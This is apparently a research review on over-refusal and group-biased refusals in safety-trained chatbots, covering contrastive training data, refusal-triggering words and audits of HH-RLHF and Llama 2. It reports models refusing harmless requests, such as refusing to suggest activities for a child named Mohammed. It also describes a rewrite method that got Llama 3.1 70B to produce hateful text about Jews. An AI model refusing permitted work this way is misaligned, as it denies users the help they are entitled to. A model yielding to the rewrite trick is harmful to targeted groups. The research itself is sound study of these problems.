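With the method, 16 of the paper's 20 refusal rates are higher than before safety training, 2 are equal and only 2 are lower. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method reduces refusals to below their starting level. Safety on SORRY-Bench was also worse than with Alpaca in all four settings, though harmful requests still succeeded much less often than before safety training.

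One starting level is doubtful. Xue and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 4.9% of OR-Bench's hard subset before their training. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who built that test, measured 87.4% for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. One team detected refusals with keywords and the other with GPT-4, but Cui and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree closely. If the higher figure is right, the matched examples reduced refusals in this case too, and the count changes to 3 below the starting level and 15 above.

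Some of the remaining refusals on this subset may also be correct. Cui and colleagues used language models to remove harmful prompts from OR-Bench, and estimated that up to 1.8% of the prompts they kept could still be harmful, or about 1,440 of 80,000. The hard subset consists of 1,319 prompts that several leading models refused. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so the subset probably contains a higher share of harmful prompts. If a third of the 1,440 ended up in the subset, they would make up 36% of it.

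The comparison between 22,000 and 248 examples varies both the amount and the content of the harmless data. A smaller experiment better separates these two factors. Xue and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Llama 3 model on looser versions of the matched examples. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the examples could omit one detail and to 60.3% when they could omit any, about the same as with Alpaca. A small dataset therefore reduced over-refusal only if its examples closely resembled the harmful prompts.

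These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bianchi and colleagues, whose model still answered ordinary instructions well when trained on 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 from Alpaca. Xue and colleagues used slightly more Alpaca data and probably only about 250 harmful prompts, since each one yields a single trigger, but their model refused nearly all mathematics problems. The weighting may explain the difference. If training draws equally often from a small harmful set and a large harmless one, the model trains on each harmful prompt dozens of times. The sizes of the two sets would then be a poor guide to the balance of examples during training.

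### Finding the words that provoke refusals

A developer who wants to add matching examples needs to know which words to cover. Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 study of single-word substitutions, *Which Words a Model Fears*, gives a way to score almost any English word by how strongly it pushes a model towards refusing.

The researchers first added a harm word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word, such as "garden", to the end of the same prompt. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reply and subtracted the neutral version from the harmful one. Averaging these differences over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words gave a single direction in the model's activity. Pushing the activity along this direction made all eight models refuse more often, and pushing it the other way had the opposite effect. For Qwen3.5-4B, they then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved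 the activity in that direction.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. The researchers added ten high-scoring words, one at a time, to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. The lowest-scoring words, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", described a style of writing, and adding them made refusals less likely. Words that the researchers had expected to reduce refusals, such as educational and professional terms, did not.

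The scores could help a developer decide which contrastive benign prompts to write, but a word's score depends on the prompts used to measure it. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words when the researchers added it to harmless prompts that the model already refused, but higher than only 70% when they added it to prompts that the model normally answered.

The scores also differ between models. The rank correlation between Qwen3.5-4B's list and those of the other seven models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. Even so, 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models, far more than chance would produce. This overlap could come from similar safety data or from the general text from which all these models learned what words mean.

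A word may provoke refusals even if it never appears in the safety data. Zhang and colleagues predicted a word's score fairly well (a correlation of 0.78) from the numbers the model uses to represent the word before reading any context. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a model that learned to refuse requests containing one slur might also react to another that it never saw in safety training. If so, counting words in a dataset would miss some words that need harmless examples. The researchers tested only finished models and say that repeating the measurements during safety training would show when the sensitivity appears.

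### Training on contrastive prompts

Adding contrastive benign prompts is the most direct remedy for this kind of imbalance, but developers may worry that it also makes a model answer harmful requests more often. Cui and colleagues found grounds for that worry when they tested 32 models on OR-Bench. Models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

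Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found almost no relationship between over-refusal and unsafe answers across 21 open models. The two studies measured slightly different things, since a model can respond to a harmful prompt without refusing and still give a safe answer. Cui and colleagues also measured over-refusal on prompts selected because leading models refused them. Neither correlation can show what happens when a developer changes one model's data. In Cui and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B refused 37.7% of the hard harmless prompts and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, refused 3.0%, but the two models differ in much more than their contrastive data.

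In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate about 15,000 harmless training prompts that look harmful, keeping only those that at least one model refused. The training replies explain which reading of the request is safe, answer that reading, and warn about the unsafe one. The researchers trained five base models, which had no earlier safety tuning, on 12,000 examples from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject.

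Tülu 3's data already contains prompts from WildGuardMix. If the researchers sampled the 12,000 examples at random from Tülu 3's 940,000, about 640 of them came from WildGuardMix. The experiment therefore tests whether contrastive prompts can reduce the over-refusal of models trained partly on WildGuardMix prompts.

The table gives the share of responses the researchers counted as successful, without and with the FalseReject examples, for four of the five models.

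| Base model | FalseReject test (harmless) | OR-Bench, hard subset (harmless) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 70.1% → 95.6% | 56.5% → 69.6% | 90.4% → 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.4% → 97.1% | 56.5% → 69.6% | 94.4% → 94.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.5% → 99.2% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% → 98.8% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 94.7% → 95.6% |

(The OR-Bench figures for the two smallest models are identical, which may be a copying error.)

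Over-refusal fell in every model, and safety on SORRY-Bench improved or stayed about the same. This is good evidence that over-refusal can be reduced without making a model less safe. The improvement was much larger on FalseReject's own test than on OR-Bench, as expected, because FalseReject's training and test prompts come from the same pipeline. The OR-Bench scores better indicate how models handle unfamiliar prompts, and the two larger models still failed on 23% to 35% of the OR-Bench prompts.

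The scoring makes the results look slightly better than they are. A response counts as a success if it engages with the request but avoids harmful content, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. The FalseReject examples teach this kind of response, so a model could score well on both types of test by giving it to every alarming prompt, without being able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a model would still be more useful than one that refuses, but people whose innocent questions sound alarming would always get a warning.

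The style of the replies may also explain why safety held up here but declined in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. Their matched examples pair harmless prompts with ordinary answers, which may encourage a model to comply with anything similar, while the FalseReject replies show it how to avoid the harmful part. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same 1,300 FalseReject prompts, one with ordinary answers and one with the cautious replies, and comparing how often each helps with harmful requests.

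## Does biased data cause biased refusals?

The claim that biased safety data causes the biased refusals of today's chatbots rests on four premises:

1. Some groups appear more often in harmful examples, while others appear more often in harmless ones.
2. Training on such data makes a model refuse more often for some groups than for others.
3. Developers trained deployed models on data with a similar imbalance.
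4. No other cause explains the unequal refusals as well.

Researchers can test the first two premises with any public dataset and a model small enough to retrain. The last two are harder to test because they concern particular models, and developers rarely publish their safety data. Someone could accept that unbalanced data can produce unequal refusals and still doubt that it did so in GPT-4o.

### Where the groups appear

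The most detailed evidence for the first premise is *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the audit of HH-RLHF. About 74% of the dataset's 160,800 training conversations come from its helpfulness portion, and the rest are attacks from its harmlessness portion. The auditors searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the attacks, while "American", "old" and "young" were more frequent in the requests for help.

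Some of these counts are less informative than they seem because the words have other meanings. For example, a question about an old house contains "old" but isn't about elderly people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" seldom have a second meaning, so their counts are better evidence of an imbalance between groups.

The auditors also read 4,200 of the attack conversations, about a tenth of the total. In each, a worker had chosen the less harmful of two replies, and the auditors judged the chosen reply. Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7% were harmful, and the worker had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were unhelpful, such as confused questions or strings of symbols. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, the new labels agreed only moderately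 with the first (a kappa of 0.50), but the size of each category hardly changed.

A model given these preferences is therefore trained on few good refusals and on almost four times as many cases in which the preferred response to an attack was a failure to help.

A similar imbalance exists in older data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6%, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. But "feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than in others, and "bisexual" was rarer in them.

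The first premise is therefore true of at least two datasets and some groups. It remains a plausible guess for WildGuardMix because no count has been published.

### Retraining with and without the identity terms

To test the second premise, the auditors trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of HH-RLHF. They chose old models without extensive safety training so that any refusals the models learned would come from the dataset.

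One version contained only the helpfulness half of the dataset, and another contained all of it. The filtered version left out the 6,724 training conversations (4.2%) whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity terms. Training first taught each model to imitate the preferred replies, then made two more passes through the data with DPO.

The auditors tested the models on XSTest and on XS-ID, their own set of 2,500 prompts. They built XS-ID by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into the same XSTest prompts about discrimination, some harmless and some harmful. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

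After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the harmless XS-ID prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". Every term was placed in the same sentences, so differences in the surrounding wording can't explain these gaps. The auditors say the refusal rates seem to follow how the terms are distributed between the two halves of the data, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. When trained on the filtered data, GPT-2 refused less often for almost every term.

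The next table gives the results on XSTest. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Helpfulness half only | Full dataset | Identity terms filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

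Adding the attack conversations made all three models refuse far more often, so the safety data clearly caused refusals. The effect of the identity terms is much less clear. Filtering lowered GPT-2's refusals of harmless prompts by 10.6 percentage points, but it also lowered its refusals of harmful prompts by 12.1 points. The odds of a refusal fell by about 41% for harmless prompts and 39% for harmful ones, as we would expect if filtering had made GPT-2 less likely to refuse in general. OPT's results fit the premise that biased data causes biased refusals somewhat better, since its odds fell by 22% for harmless prompts and 13% for harmful ones. Pythia refused slightly more harmless prompts after filtering.

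GPT-2's improvement can't have come only from prompts about groups, either. Only one of XSTest's ten types of harmless prompt always names a real group, and each type has 25 prompts. Going from refusing all 25 of those prompts to refusing none would have lowered the model's overall refusal rate by 10 points, slightly less than the actual fall. In the printed examples, the filter also changed answers that have nothing to do with identity. When asked how to terminate a contract, the full-data version of Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question, while the filtered version explained the notice period.

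This may be because the filter removed some of the conversations in which confusion was the preferred reply. A fourth version of the data, with 6,724 conversations removed at random in the same proportions from each half, would have helped separate this effect from the effect of the identity terms.

The 92% figure may also include confused replies. "I'm sorry, I don't understand", for example, counts as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half. GPT-2 may therefore have learned to respond to "African American" with confusion, without learning to treat the term as a sign of harm. The user gets poor service either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

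The result may also differ for current models. The largest of the three models has 2.8 billion parameters, and a more capable model may be better at telling a question about a group from an insult. But a current model has also learned much more about which groups people insult, which could strengthen the association.

The auditors did not offer the filtered dataset as an improvement. Deleting every mention of a group also deletes examples that teach a model not to insult that group. The auditors tested GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which models continue pieces of web text, and generated 25 continuations of each toxic prompt. The probability that the model produced at least one toxic continuation was 0.16 after training on the full dataset and 0.24 after training on the filtered one.

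### Adding harmless examples instead

Dixon and colleagues at Google's subsidiary Jigsaw ran an experiment with the control that the HH-RLHF audit lacks. Their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". To the 127,820 training comments, they added 4,620 pieces of Wikipedia article text as harmless examples, each containing one of the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic comments. They added enough text for each term to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the dataset as a whole. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. For the control, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of article text instead.

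They tested all versions on 77,000 short sentences made by inserting identity terms into toxic and harmless templates. To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues added up how far the false-positive rate for each term was from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

| | Original data | With random text | With matched text |
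|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| The same measure for false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Accuracy of ranking on ordinary comments (AUC) | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

(AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a toxic comment above a harmless one.)

With 51 terms, a single classifier's total could not exceed 51, so these sums presumably pool the ten classifiers trained for each version. If so, a typical term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points with the original data and about 10 with the matched text.

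This is the cleanest evidence that an imbalance between groups causes unequal errors. Adding matched text reduced the disparity and left the classifier about as good at detecting toxic comments. Random text did not help, just as ordinary harmless prompts barely helped in the invented "exploit" example. But the classifier was a small network trained on comments, and it resembles a guard model more than a chat model. About 70% of the original disparity also remained, so either the added text was a poor substitute for harmless comments or the disparity was not due only to the number of examples.

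A newer study also found that correcting for numbers was not enough. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect bias against nine kinds of identity, such as religion and disability. They tried giving more weight to the kinds with fewer examples, but gaps in detection persisted. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because extra weight increases the influence of existing examples without adding variety, and some kinds of bias may be harder to recognise. The study also measured detection rather than refusals.

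Google tried a different method in its ShieldGemma guard models. A language model replaced each identity term it found in the labelled training data with a random term of the same kind, such as one ethnicity with another (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *ShieldGemma*). People removed bad results, and each new example kept the label of the original.

Such swapping can give each group the same share of harmful prompts, but that share may still be high. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts about Muslims, 90 of them harmful, and 100 about Christians, 70 of them harmful. If the developer adds a copy of every prompt with the other group's name, each group has 200 prompts, 160 of them harmful. A guard model can no longer learn to treat the two groups differently, but it can still learn that a prompt about either is probably harmful. Preventing that requires more harmless prompts, as in the experiment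 by Dixon and colleagues.

The ShieldGemma paper does not show that swapping works. It reports how well the models detect harm overall and by type of harm, such as harassment, but gives no error rates by group and no comparison with a version trained without the swapped examples. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the group may still change a model's label. They attribute such changes to bias in the pretraining data, but report no experiment that tests this.

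### What deployed models learned from

The third premise has the least direct evidence. Khorramrouz and Levy found selective refusal in three models, whose developers all keep their safety data private. Khorramrouz and Levy note that even open models come with little information about how their guardrails were trained or built, and they leave linking refusals to particular datasets to future research.

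The case for the premise is therefore circumstantial. The auditors report that developers have used HH-RLHF to train more than 200 models on Hugging Face. They also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset and could classify 96 of them. According to their table, only 16 had used the data, and eight of those had used it to compare training methods, with no particular interest in safety. The other eight include the technical reports on Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models. Use here includes training, evaluation and building new datasets, so a paper's inclusion among the 16 doesn't show that a model learned from the conversations.

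The link is firmer for guard models because several were trained on prompts written by Anthropic's workers. ShieldGemma's developers, for example, added 14,000 HH-RLHF items to 120,000 synthetic ones, then selected 10,500 from the combined pool for training. But each team relabelled its prompts, and ShieldGemma's also swapped identity terms, so the balance of groups in the final data may differ from what the auditors found.

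Widespread use of the same prompts makes a shared imbalance likely, but it is weak evidence of how large that imbalance is. A large company may add many harmless questions about religion or ethnicity to the public data, and outsiders couldn't tell.

### Llama 2 and the name Mohammed

Llama 2 is the best-documented deployed model whose refusals of harmless prompts differ between groups. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues tested its three chat versions in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024). Three of these researchers later worked on the HH-RLHF audit.

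The researchers started from the stereotypes in ToxiGen, which Meta had used to check Llama 2 for toxicity. From each stereotype they wrote a harmless sentence for the model to complete. For example, the stereotype that Muslims are terrorists became a sentence about someone getting into a plane. They inserted first names or surnames associated with different groups rather than naming the groups, for a total of 1,792 prompts. They ran each prompt three times on each of four models. At least two people labelled each of the 21,504 responses, so the results don't depend on matching phrases.

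| Response | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 91% | 74% | 75% | 55% |
| Refused | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Refused with a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Gave a harmful answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The remaining responses were partial answers or nonsense.)

Muslim names had the highest refusal rates, at 22%, 27% and 40% in the three Llama 2 models from smallest to largest. The rates for white American names were 2%, 4% and 26%. When asked what activity Mohammed had signed his children up for, the 70-billion-parameter model declined to suggest anything that might promote violence, but when the name was John, it chose an art class. A toxicity classifier like the one Meta had used flagged none of the responses, because the refusals were polite.

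The size of the gaps between groups is less certain than their direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the paper reports the highest rate of harmful refusals for Muslim names, at 2%, but a rate of 3% for all names, so one of these figures must be wrong. The researchers also had Llama 2 suggest the names for each group, which may have favoured names that the model strongly associates with a group. Well-known names such as Mohammed and Fatima did lead to more refusals than Shaheen and Jafar.

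Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that Meta fitted Llama 2 too closely to popular safety tests and that safety training covered up stereotypes from pretraining without removing them. They could not check either idea because Meta had not disclosed enough about the training.

Counting identity terms in Llama 2's safety data would not have predicted these refusals, because "Mohammed" is not an identity term. The safety data may have taught the model to refuse more requests containing the word "Muslim", and the model may have extended this to names it associated with Muslims. Alternatively, pretraining may have already linked "Mohammed" with terrorism, and safety training may only have taught the model to refuse anything that seemed violent. In that case, Llama 2 would refuse unequally even if its safety data treated every group the same.

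### Stereotypes from pretraining

Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 1, which had much less safety training and refused nothing, shows that safety training produced the refusals. It can't show where the inequality came from, because a model that never refuses has equal refusal rates for all groups, however strong its stereotypes. Llama 1 also received its sentences in a different format and had different pretraining, so the base version of Llama 2 would have been a better comparison for most purposes.

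The same problem affects a newer attempt to separate the two causes. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested whether models refuse a joke more often when one group targets another than when the roles are reversed. It included xAI's Grok, a less restricted model, to help show which biases come from training data and which from safety alignment. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google refused more often when a skinny person joked about a fat person than the reverse, with an asymmetry of 21.3% to 43.8%. Grok's asymmetry was zero. This could mean that safety training created the asymmetry in the other four models, or that Grok agreed to write nearly all of these jokes. This pair had the largest asymmetry in its category, so its figures are not typical.

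Stronger evidence for the role of pretraining comes from reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on the same preference data with the same settings, but from different base models, Llama and Gemma. The reward models differed systematically in the values they favoured. The preference data could not have caused these differences because it was the same for both, and the differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of training data. The study measured values, not refusals for different groups, but it shows that what a model learned earlier can persist through the kind of training that also teaches it to refuse.

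Reward models also provide some evidence for the opposite view. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model based on Gemma 2, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres". The paper also found that the reward models systematically gave low scores to mentions of Black people, Jews and homosexuals in longer answers.

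Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this as a side effect. If workers mostly saw a group's name in offensive replies, and rejected those replies, a reward model could learn to penalise the name itself. A chat model trained with those scores might then avoid discussing the group. But the researchers did not retrain any reward models or test whether chat models trained with these scores refuse more often. They also found that more frequent words get higher scores, which could account for part of the penalty.

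Pretraining and safety data may well combine to bias refusals. The models trained only on the helpful half of HH-RLHF hardly ever refused, so pretraining alone is not enough to cause refusals. But it could determine which groups a model refuses to discuss once safety data has taught it to refuse.

### Policy, filters and the form of the reply

A developer may also have decided to protect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences between developers' models to deliberate choices about training, and the differences between groups to gaps in the training data. They infer both causes from the behaviour of finished models, and either cause could explain either difference.

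Policy and data can both explain the same unequal refusals, because developers usually put a policy into effect through data. A company that wanted to be strict about antisemitism could add thousands of refusals of antisemitic requests to its training data. An audit would find the imbalance, and retraining would confirm that it caused the unequal refusals, but calling the data "biased" would hide the fact that someone had chosen it. Only the company's instructions to its data team could show whether the imbalance was intended. Google has published its policy for ShieldGemma, which defines hate speech to cover race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics without ranking them.

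Refusals of harmless prompts are better evidence that the bias is accidental, because developers are unlikely to have a policy against a chatbot guessing which class Mohammed's children had joined.

Khorramrouz and Levy also found that Llama 3.1 70B would often target a group it had refused to target if they asked it to rewrite harmful text it had already written about another group. For example, they had it write a news report blaming Taoists for global conflicts, then asked it to rewrite the report about Jews. Two annotators checked 500 of these attempts and judged that about 90% had succeeded. Either a policy of protecting Jewish people or a simple reaction to the word "Jews" should have made the model refuse the rewrite. The refusals may therefore depend on the form of the request as well as on the group. Form also affected refusals when Bianchi and colleagues trained models on harmful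 questions and tested them with commands.

Separate filters are the easiest alternative explanation to test, because researchers can sometimes switch them off. Gemini's adjustable filter made little difference in Khorramrouz and Levy's tests, so it probably didn't cause Gemini's unequal refusals. Google could still have other safeguards that users can't adjust. Chehbouni and colleagues describe no filter around Llama 2, so its refusals presumably came from the chat model itself.

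The replies in the safety data also affect over-refusal. Kim and Kim trained models on the same harmful prompts, paired with stock refusals, explanations of the danger, or both. The models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless prompts, and this remained true as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048. Since all the models had the same imbalance in their prompts, counting identity terms in the prompts would not be enough to predict how often a model over-refuses. Kim and Kim did not compare groups, so it is unknown whether explanations also narrow the gaps between groups.

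### The experiment that is missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the balance of groups in a current chat model's safety data and then measured the model's refusals for each group. Nobody appears to have done this with WildGuardMix either. In the closest work, Xue and colleagues retrained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to study refusal triggers but did not compare groups. Casula and Tonelli balanced groups in generated data, but they trained hate-speech classifiers rather than chat models.

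An informative version of the experiment would swap groups in the safety data and leave pretraining unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless prompts about Muslims and 5% of those about Christians. Researchers could exchange "Muslim" and "Christian" throughout its safety data and repeat the safety training from the same base model. The gap should reverse if the safety data caused all of it, and stay the same if pretraining did.

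A result in between would give a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. If the new model refused prompts about Christians 5 points more often than those about Muslims, the gap would have gone from 15 points to −5. Half the sum of these figures, 5 points, would be the part that did not depend on the swap, and half the difference, 10 points, would be the part that came from the safety data. This assumes that the two causes add up, which may be wrong if safety training amplifies stereotypes that a model already has.

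A university team could run this experiment. Each training run in the HH-RLHF audit took about four hours on four data-centre graphics processors. The developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 publish their training data, including the prompts they took from WildGuardMix, so outsiders could make the swap in data used to train current models. The main difficulty would be prompts whose details fit only one group, such as a question about fasting during Ramadan. Researchers would have to rewrite these prompts or remove them from every version they compare.
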